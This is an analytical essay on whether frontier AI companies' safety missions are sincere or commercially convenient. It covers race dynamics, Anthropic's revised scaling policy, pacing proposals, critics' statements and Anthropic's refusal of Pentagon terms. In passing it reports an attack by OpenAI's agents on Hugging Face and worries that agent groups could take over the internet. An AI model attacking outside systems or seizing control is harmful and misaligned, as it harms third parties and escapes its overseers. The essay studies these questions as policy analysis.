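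The industry's political spending has had mixed results. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's gifts to Trump's incoming administration brought it clear influence over policy. But White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million on the midterms, and that most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Bores thought that even the campaign against him had drawn attention to AI.

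The companies' expertise and the rivalry with China also explain much of their influence. Officials depend on companies for information about unreleased models and would have to listen to whoever built them. Senators in Leach's hearings admired American innovation but also worried about Chinese AI, and that worry helps Nvidia, which sells chips and makes no promise about AGI, as much as it helps OpenAI. Mission language may add to these advantages by making executives seem less self-interested, as it did for Altman in 2023, but senators would have invited him anyway because he had the world's most talked-about product.

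### Officials who resent the mission

Anthropic's safety positions have made it enemies in government. In its S-1, the company warned investors that its public positions on AI regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It said the government might, for example, investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in contracts and in visa decisions for its staff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

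Anthropic had already lost federal business after it refused certain military uses of its models. In June 2026 the government put export controls on its models, and Fortune (2026) reported that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, was celebrating his department's earlier break with the company. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against the controls, relying on expertise rather than goodwill.

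Some of Anthropic's critics took its side over the controls. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who work on technology policy at two free-market think tanks, wrote that the government's intervention was "nothing to celebrate", whatever people thought of Anthropic's regulatory strategy. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* also quotes them as fearing that companies would release new models more slowly if the government kept using this power without explanation.

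According to a passage in Anthropic's S-1 that Lansing quotes, regulators have also used the company's disclosures as grounds for treating it more strictly than less transparent competitors. An opportunistic company would have good reason to disclose less after that. Anthropic told investors that it would probably continue its political advocacy, which is some evidence that it means what it says about safety, though it may also hope for a friendlier government later.

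Anthropic has kept its access to President Trump despite his hostility. In September 2026, Trump mocked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "perfect little angel." That same month, the two had a private dinner and reportedly discussed AI regulation, and Amodei attended Trump's summit for AI executives. A president who dislikes a company's mission may still want to talk to its chief executive if the company builds some of the most powerful AI in the world.

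OpenAI's start as a charity also brought it more supervision, from the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

### Are warnings of extinction an industry tactic?

Sacks' phrase "fear-mongering" sums up an older charge, made on both the left and the right, that AI companies warn of extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract officials from harms AI already causes, and to get a say over the rules.

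*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) treats the value of extinction warnings to companies as one complication in a many-sided dispute between researchers. Those who study present harms, such as biased decisions and poor working conditions, complain that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from their work and helps companies recruit. Those who worry about losing control of AI reply that their critics dismiss the danger without good arguments. According to the paper, both groups distrust technology companies and want stronger regulation.

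In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely replied that if the warnings served the technology industry, its richest companies should have been the loudest in giving them, but most of their leaders played the danger down. Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos had called it overhyped, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had compared AI to a microwave oven. Among the heads of the largest technology companies, only Musk said plainly that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

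The warnings came mainly from the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, some of whom had been worried before they had a product to sell. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. As OpenAI grew, he spoke of extinction less, and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention it. Lovely attributes this change to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, which suggests that the subject had stopped helping executives.

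Lovely also pointed to SB 1047, a bill about catastrophes. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it. If OpenAI had been issuing warnings to get regulation that would hurt its rivals, it would have had good reason to support the bill.

This reply is a good answer to the idea of an industry-wide conspiracy, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that the warnings helped the companies that made them. Altman's early statements are decent evidence that he was sincere in 2015. Still, OpenAI's fear of what a rival might build helped it attract its first donors and staff, and Lovely himself thinks OpenAI has gained more than anyone from this kind of hype. A cynic could say that OpenAI used the fear while it was useful and dropped it once it had paying customers.

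OpenAI's and Anthropic's chief executives were warning loudly again by September 2026. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that July had given them a new reason to worry. The timing looks convenient because both companies had by then filed confidentially to sell shares, but Altman postponed OpenAI's listing while he was giving the warnings.

Anthropic's draft bill is more troubling than the timing of any speech. Someone who sincerely feared a catastrophe would want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model quickly, including their own. Amodei may fear both a catastrophe and an administration that has already punished his company, but the draft protects Anthropic better against the administration than against a catastrophe.

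## Does serving humanity justify racing to build the technology?

Anthropic tells lawmakers that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and it is building that AI about as fast as anyone. OpenAI's founders took a similar position in 2015. Both companies have justified it with much the same argument, which has three premises:

- People will build advanced AI whether or not this company does.
- Some builders are more careful than others.
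- Only companies at the front of the field can influence how the technology turns out.

If all three are true, a careful company that stays out of the race makes it easier for a careless one to win, so the careful company should join. This conclusion is convenient for companies because it turns ordinary business goals into duties. Raising more money than a rival, hiring the rival's researchers and releasing a better model all become ways of protecting humanity.

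### From Google to China

In an email to Musk on May 25, 2015, Altman argued that nobody could stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American program that built the atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would build one. A month later, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals. He proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use it for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious.

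The 2018 Charter added the third premise by claiming that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge to be effective. But OpenAI also worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with any safer rival that came close to building AGI.

Anthropic's founders then made the same argument about OpenAI. Seven OpenAI employees left to start the company, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology, former employees told Nolan. Musk, who had helped start OpenAI because he feared DeepMind, added another competitor when he started xAI in 2023.

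Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company set out to make AI less dangerous than it would be "if we didn't exist". It would publish safety methods that others could copy, and attract recruits with responsible practices that rivals would then have to match. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and says those companies soon become much more interested in it. He calls this kind of competition a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that it works better for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

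In these arguments, the main rival is now often China. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In June 2026 he proposed tighter export controls on AI chips and a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and keep adversaries out of them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Two months later, David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, also cited China, but to argue against Amodei. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes an exchange in which Sacks wrote that a regulator that tested models before release would "handicap the U.S. relative to China". Fear of China can therefore support either Amodei's regulated race or Sacks' unregulated one. It is a reason to care about speed, but it doesn't settle how much safety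 to give up for speed.

### How joining the race can raise the risk

Suppose a careless builder working alone has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful company then enters the race, with a 50% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. If nothing else changed, the total risk would fall to 15%.

But the careless builder now has a rival, and may skip some tests to stay ahead. If the careless builder's risk rises to 25%, the total risk is half of 10% plus half of 25%, or 17.5%, so the careful company has still helped. At 30%, the total is back to 20%, and the careful company has made no difference. Above 30%, it has made the world more dangerous, despite being much more careful than its rival.

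| Careless builder's risk once it has a rival | Total risk if the entrant's risk stays at 10% | Total risk if racing raises the entrant's risk to 15% | Total risk if the entrant later quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 17.5% | 20% |
| 25% | 17.5% | 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 20% | 22.5% | 30% |
| 35% | 22.5% | 25% | 35% |

The third column allows for the careful company having to hurry too. If racing raises its risk to 15%, entering stops helping once the careless builder's risk reaches 25%. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, says companies have hurried in this way. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

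The last column shows the risk if the careless builder keeps cutting corners after its rival leaves. In the bottom row, the careful company should not have entered, because doing so raised the total risk from 20% to 22.5%. But quitting now would raise it to 35%. The more recklessness a company has provoked, the stronger its reason to stay in the race, even if it had no good reason to enter.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and founders estimate their own company's risk. If the entrant is actually as dangerous as its rival, at 20%, any extra recklessness makes entering harmful.

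### Why teams that fear disaster still cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, explains how competition could make teams careless as they race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (certain disaster if it wins) to 1 (no risk). Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The teams also have a level of "enmity", from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad for them as a disaster.

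Suppose two teams can see each other's progress, one is 0.4 ahead in capability, and each values the other's safe victory half as much as its own (an enmity of 0.5). If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, meaning an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a level below 0.4. That would give the other team at best about a 40% chance of a safe victory, which it values about as much as an 80% chance of the leader winning safely. If the leader were any safer, the other team would do better by cutting corners to overtake it. So the leader chooses 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%.

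In this case, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity rises to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls to 0.5 and the risk of disaster rises to 50%. The teams' skill and fear of disaster are unchanged, but they care more about who wins.

"Better us than them" is a claim about how bad a rival's victory would be. Musk's fear of DeepMind and Amodei's fear of authoritarian states may be justified, but if the companies persuade everyone in the race to fear a rival's victory, they make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can increase when more teams join or when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

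The model partly supports Amodei's position on chips, because a leader that is further ahead can take more safety precautions and still win. Real companies might use the lead to increase profit instead. The model also assumes that one winner takes everything and that no team is naturally more careful than the others, so it can't show whether a careful entrant would stay careful. It also leaves out companies copying each other's safety practices, which Amodei's argument relies on.

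### Are the premises true?

The claim that someone will build advanced AI was a guess in 2015. It looks much stronger now that several American and Chinese companies are building very capable models. But belief in the claim can be self-fulfilling, since some of those companies exist because their founders believed it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei called humanity's passage to powerful AI "inevitable", yet criticized the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom as "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

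In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. The argument for racing also depends on when someone else would build the technology. If a company's entry brings powerful AI forward by two years, people have two fewer years to make it safer.

Decent evidence suggests that some AI companies are more careful than others. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades nine companies on safety. *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports that Anthropic came first in the summer 2026 index with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index uses public data and information from the companies, so it partly rewards openness about safety. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities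 grow* (Axios, 2026), Mistral said the method penalizes companies whose models anyone can download and adapt.

The grades don't fit well with the idea of a race between careful American companies and careless Chinese ones. The three failing companies are American, Chinese and French, and two other Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, passed. xAI's grade is also a reason to be wary of founders' judgment, since Musk had spent years worrying about other people's AI. Careful companies don't always stay careful, either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually relaxed earlier bans on military uses.

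The claim that only the leaders have influence is the weakest of the three. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules for its own models, in September 2023, when it was well behind OpenAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California and New York later required companies to publish such frameworks. Amodei says that a company can raise other companies' standards to some extent without being in the lead. A company that wants influence therefore has a reason to stay near the front, but little reason to race for first place.

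All three premises are factual claims, and a company benefits from believing them even if they are false. If governments could slow everyone down, the belief that they can't gives a company an excuse for not asking them to. If a company is no more careful than its rivals, it is another competitor with a better reputation. If it could have influence without leading, the need for influence doesn't justify its growth. The claim to be more careful deserves the most suspicion, because the company is judging itself.

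The conclusion also depends on the moral premise that a company may expose everyone to a 10% risk of catastrophe if a rival would otherwise expose them to 20%. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at no less than 10%, so the example isn't far-fetched. Many people would say that no company should take such a risk without the public's permission, however careless its rivals are.

### Promises to stop

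A company that wants to race responsibly can say in advance when it would stop. OpenAI did this in its Charter by promising to step aside. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited this promise and the cap on investors' returns as evidence that the company had the right incentives. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omitted the promise to step aside.

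Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. If many companies will share AGI, there may be no single winner for OpenAI to step aside for. But the promise had also become more awkward, because by September Karpf thought that Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-conscious company, was winning the race. OpenAI had always judged for itself whether a rival shared its values, so it could have kept the promise without ever having to act on it.

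Anthropic's promise was firmer. Under its 2023 policy, the company committed to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a version that no longer commits it to pause regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

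- It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but even a long laboratory trial didn't settle whether they were dangerous.
- Governments had moved slowly on safety and now cared more about competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report had called the highest level of security against theft by governments "currently not possible".

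Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also makes an argument like the one in the last column of the table. In this argument, if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

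Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until the lead is gone. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will wait until it can too. It makes no promise to delay when a careless rival is about as far along.

The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and it admits that its original commitment applied "without regard to" whether they did the same. It also says that the situation it fears, in which a pause would leave careless developers in front, "has not yet arisen". So it withdrew the promise before keeping it would have required a large sacrifice. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely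 think it broke its commitments.

A company could also use the new reasoning to continue at almost any level of risk, as long as a rival's was higher. As a partial check, Anthropic now requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report when a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Otherwise, the report needs approval only from the chief executive and one other officer.

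### Slowing down alone

Seven months after dropping the commitment, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for a slowdown, because AI had started to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to make their models safer.

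Six weeks later Anthropic filed its S-1, in which Mowshowitz found a plan to automate AI research, the process Amodei wanted to slow down. The two positions are consistent if he wants everyone to slow down and expects to keep racing until they do.

On November 30 Amodei went a little further, saying that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on improving future models. Anthropic also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Parekh (2026), a newsletter on the AI business, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the voluntary wait could grow over time.

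In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day wait. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 instead of stopping. He also supposes that AI will go through six more generations before reaching a critical level, in which case waits of 14 days per generation would add up to 12 weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days to 12 to 18 months.

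So the legal version could gain roughly the year that Amodei says would make a big difference, and Anthropic's own version would gain a fraction of it. Both figures are probably too high, because other research would continue during the waits. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. They had already been volatile, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as much of a sacrifice.

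### Asking permission to slow down together

A company that can't safely slow down alone could agree with its rivals to slow down together, but antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors because companies that agree to hold back their products can harm customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an earlier request from Anthropic for regulators to issue guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation are legal. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging", said they would need government support, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work needn't wait for a waiver.

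On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now includes xAI. They allege that company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounts to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will need more evidence than the public statements, since several executives can favor the same policy without an agreement. But the lawsuit shows that the companies' legal worries had some basis.

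An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages companies from cooperating on safety, and that a coordinated pause is the hardest case. It quotes a leading company saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

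A slowdown agreement would solve the problem Anthropic describes, but it would also suit a company that wanted to protect its position, because it would save every company money on computing power and make it easier for the leaders to stay ahead. Karpf similarly grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

An exemption that covered only safety tests and ways to verify a pause, with officials present, would do little to help companies raise prices. A waiting period set by law, as Amodei proposed in November, wouldn't require a private agreement.

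### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control. It also says the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

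More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories rarely agree on anything about AI. They include AI safety researchers, AI ethicists, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Oliver Hart, the economist whose theory explains why public companies tend to abandon their social commitments, also signed. Some signatories, such as Hugging Face's Thomas Wolf, run AI companies and might gain if Anthropic's reputation suffered, but many are academics with no obvious stake.

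The charge about racing is largely fair, given what Anthropic told its investors. The charge about lobbying has some support in the company's draft bill. But the statement is wrong to say that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges, because the company announced the change and published its reasons the same day.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement four months after his organization gave Anthropic the highest grade of any company in its index. The two judgments are compatible, because that grade was only a C+.

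An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of AI that puts "safety and humans at the center". Amodei answers the critics more fully in his essay of November 30. He admits to "many mistakes" but thinks that Anthropic's record supports its strategy, and he says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

Amodei compares the world with one in which Anthropic doesn't exist and its rivals race anyway. But Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warns of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Anthropic could fit that description even if it is safer than its rivals.

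## Can a mission be sincere and profitable at once?

Hendrycks warns that a company can deceive itself, which is different from accusing it of lying. Anthropic's founders could believe everything they say about humanity and still run a company that mostly serves itself. A company could also stick to its mission and make a fortune from it. Critics therefore can't judge a company's sincerity from its profits alone.

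### What the defenders get right

A promise can be sincere and still benefit the company that makes it. Outsiders can learn little about a company's sincerity from such a promise, which is a reason to look for better evidence rather than assume bad faith.

Money may also be a means to the mission. Amodei said on a podcast in July 2025 that his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% three or four years later. According to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, he thinks only AI can solve biological problems that are "beyond human scale". Someone who believes this has a reason to raise billions of dollars other than wanting to be rich.

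If this defense is right and profit is a means to the mission, the company should sometimes turn down money that doesn't serve the mission. For example, Amodei (2026) says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. That is a lot of money, but the decision also fitted the hard line on China that Anthropic was urging on Washington. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach expects more such conflicts because the mission requires Anthropic to stay at the frontier, and doing business on that scale increasingly sets the mission against revenue and customers.

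A company can also become more sincere about its mission over time. Musk wanted OpenAI's launch announcement mainly to attract talent, but the people it attracted could then have held the founders to that mission, as Besley and Ghatak's theory predicts.

This works only if the believers have some influence. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that Anthropic's leaders have broken or walked back safety commitments, and that employees and applicants should treat the company more like a normal one. If people trust Anthropic because so many believers work there, the believers may be reassuring outsiders without restraining its leaders.

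### Believing what pays

An executive who benefits from a belief may come to hold it sincerely. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested a similar effect in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of participants were assigned opposing sides of a real lawsuit over a road accident and tried to agree on a settlement for real money. Of the pairs who learned their sides before reading the case file, 28% failed to agree, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. Participants who already knew their side seem to have read the same facts in its favor.

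Executives at an AI company have to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, whether a rival is more careless, and whether the public is better off if their company leads. None of these questions has a clear answer, but one answer is usually worth billions of dollars more to the company than the other, and the executives know which one before they look at the evidence.

Private documents are more useful for exposing lies than self-deception. Brockman's journal shows that he knew he wanted to be rich and worried about doing wrong, but someone who had stopped noticing that conflict would not have written about it.

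The experiment involved a single negotiation between people with no stake in the case beyond the payment. Executives have colleagues, critics and years in which to notice mistakes, which might correct the bias. But most of their colleagues own shares in the same company and may share the bias.

### How growth favors a convenient reading

An industry can drift toward profit even if nobody in it deceives themselves. Suppose ten AI companies start out the same size, all with sincere founders. Five think that benefiting humanity means getting AI to people quickly, and five think it means testing for longer. Investors prefer the quick companies, which double in size every year while the others grow by 20%. After five years, founders who think speed serves humanity run 93% of the industry, though no founder has lied or changed their mind.

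In November 2023, most of the OpenAI directors who had fired Sam Altman lost their seats. This left the company with leaders who read its mission in a way that kept the company growing.

Selection also explains why all the frontier companies think their missions require them to build advanced AI. An organization that thought otherwise wouldn't be a frontier company, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

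A stock market listing could add to the pressure on a company's mission. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* describes a scenario in which OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot while Anthropic holds back. Analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe, even if holding back was the right decision.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* makes a similar argument about the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Anthropic was worth $4 billion in its early years, when it had the commitment, and $380 billion when it removed it. A pause would have cost far more by then, so the company's leaders could have made the change without becoming any less sincere. The dates also fit the reasons Anthropic gave for the change.

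Investors don't always prefer the less careful company. Anthropic has grown very quickly with a reputation for caution, and business customers have their own reasons to want reliable models. The selection argument therefore implies that companies will tend to keep the precautions customers like and drop the ones that only protect other people.

### Why private motives settle little

Amodei told the same podcast that he co-founded Anthropic partly because he doubted the sincerity of leaders elsewhere. He said that for safety work to succeed, a company's leaders must be "people whose motivations are sincere". He has a point, since no rule or contract covers every decision, and a sincere leader will probably handle the unexpected ones better.

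But outsiders can't see motives, and the leaders may be wrong about their own. Sincere leaders can also lose control of a company, as OpenAI's directors did, or hand it to successors who read the mission differently. People who could be harmed by AI mostly need to know what a company will do when caution is expensive. In the same interview, Amodei asked for "more people willing to go against their interest". Outsiders can sometimes check whether a company has acted against its own interest.

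### A test

The best decisions to examine are those where the mission pointed one way and money the other. Three questions help to judge how much such a decision reveals:

- **Was the cost clear in advance?** A company that stumbled into a loss didn't choose it.
- **Was the decision hard to undo?** A company that can reverse course next month is risking only a month's revenue.
- **Did the loss last?** A sacrifice that the company could expect to earn back is closer to an investment. Luck that nobody could have foreseen shouldn't count against it.

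These questions help show whether an opportunist would have made the same choice. Suppose half of all companies with a mission are sincere, and that 60% of the sincere ones but only 10% of the opportunists would make a certain sacrifice. Then 86% of the companies that make it are sincere. If opportunists could expect to earn most of the money back, perhaps 50% of them would make the sacrifice too. In that case, only 55% of the companies that make it would be sincere, barely more than the original 50%.

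The table applies the test to four decisions from 2026. Mythos is Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity work, and GPT-6.1 Astra is a model OpenAI had planned to release in October.

| Decision | Cost | Gain | Result of the test | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses to lift its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | A $200 million contract, other federal work and, by its own account, billions in lost business | First place in the app charts, more sign-ups, admiration | Clear in advance, hard to undo, partly recovered | That it would refuse if refusing threatened its survival |
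| Anthropic restricts access to Mythos | Sales to everyone without access; amount unknown | Less risk of blame for an attack; a reputation for power and care | Clear in advance, easy to undo, recovery unknown | That fear of liability wasn't the main reason |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Revenue from an October release; amount unknown | Less risk of another incident | Fairly clear in advance, easy to undo, probably recovered in large part | That it would hold back a model that was dangerous only to outsiders |
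| OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | Their expertise, and perhaps the candor of colleagues | Firmer control of sensitive information | The two sides disagree about whether the mission was at stake | Whether the three broke the rules, or why OpenAI chose dismissal |

### Anthropic's refusal at the Pentagon

Anthropic already did a lot of military work. It was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where officials used them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. It had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

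In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Amodei refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through a later court opinion.

Amodei knew roughly what Anthropic risked by keeping its limits on Claude. Tom's Hardware reported that the Pentagon had threatened to cancel the company's $200 million contract. Amodei wrote that officials had also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label they had never given an American company, and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. He pointed out that these two threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

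The refusal did not permanently rule out fully autonomous weapons. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, but he wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense. He objected that today's AI isn't reliable enough for them, and he offered to help the department improve it. Anthropic could therefore drop its limit on autonomous weapons without breaking a promise once its models improve. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation* (2026) reports that some experts blame years of AI marketing for persuading the government to use the technology for high-stakes tasks.

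On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its products removed within 180 days. Anthropic sued. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales* lists the costs its executives described to the court:

- The company expected to lose at once more than $150 million a year in recurring revenue from the Defense Department.
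- A partner had switched to a rival's model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, ending expected revenue of more than $100 million.
- The dispute had disrupted talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million, and one financial technology customer had halved a $10 million contract.
- Across the whole business, the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

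The executives wanted the court to block the designation, so they had reason to emphasize the damage. But by June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune. Accepting the terms Anthropic had refused would probably not have won all of it back then.

### Did Anthropic get the money back?

Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude overtook ChatGPT in American app downloads on February 28, two days after the refusal. Fortune (2026) found that Claude's free active users had increased by more than 60% since the start of the year, and that daily sign-ups had quadrupled. OpenAI had signed its own contract with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It said it had secured the safeguards Anthropic wanted, but 9to5Mac reported that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by 295%.

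Anthropic could have guessed that some people would admire its stand, but it could hardly have counted on a rival signing the same day. Claude's time at the top was also brief, and Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses.

Hobart (2026) reports in *Understanding Anthropic* that the company's revenue still grew by 132% in the first quarter of 2026 and by 144% in the second, when it reached $11.6 billion. The Defense Department revenue that Anthropic expected to lose immediately, about $38 million a quarter, was around 0.3% of its second-quarter revenue. Hobart credits the growth largely to software engineers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the refusal probably had little to do with it.

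Axios pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic's refusal and its limits on Mythos had lowered its overall revenue, and gave as one reason that the company wasn't yet public. Going public has helped only a little, because Anthropic now has to publish what it earned, but that doesn't show what it would have earned if Amodei had said yes.

What Anthropic could expect in February matters more to the test than the final total. It had to choose between a certain contract and a fight with a hostile government, just before trying to sell shares to the public. An opportunist might still have refused to give in, because doing so could have angered staff who had joined for the mission. Even then, the mission would have been constraining the company through its staff, as the defenders say it can.

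*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, rejects the charge of hypocrisy because Anthropic made a real and continuing sacrifice. Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 gives this view some support. He thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. If the refusal had been mainly a sales tactic, Anthropic might have emphasized it more to investors.

The timing makes it harder to give a simple verdict on Anthropic. It dropped its commitment to pause on February 24, the day Amodei met Hegseth, and within three days it had kept another promise by refusing the Pentagon, at great expense. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes a company that sometimes does admirable things "at substantial cost" and at other times deeply disappoints him. One difference is that refusing the Pentagon cost money, while a long pause could have left Anthropic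 behind the frontier.

### The Pentagon dispute in court

Anthropic's mission also became part of its legal case. In the complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, the company said it was founded on the belief that AI should do as much good as possible for humanity, and accused the government of retaliating against it "for expressing that principle". A company that had turned down a contract over price could not have made this argument.

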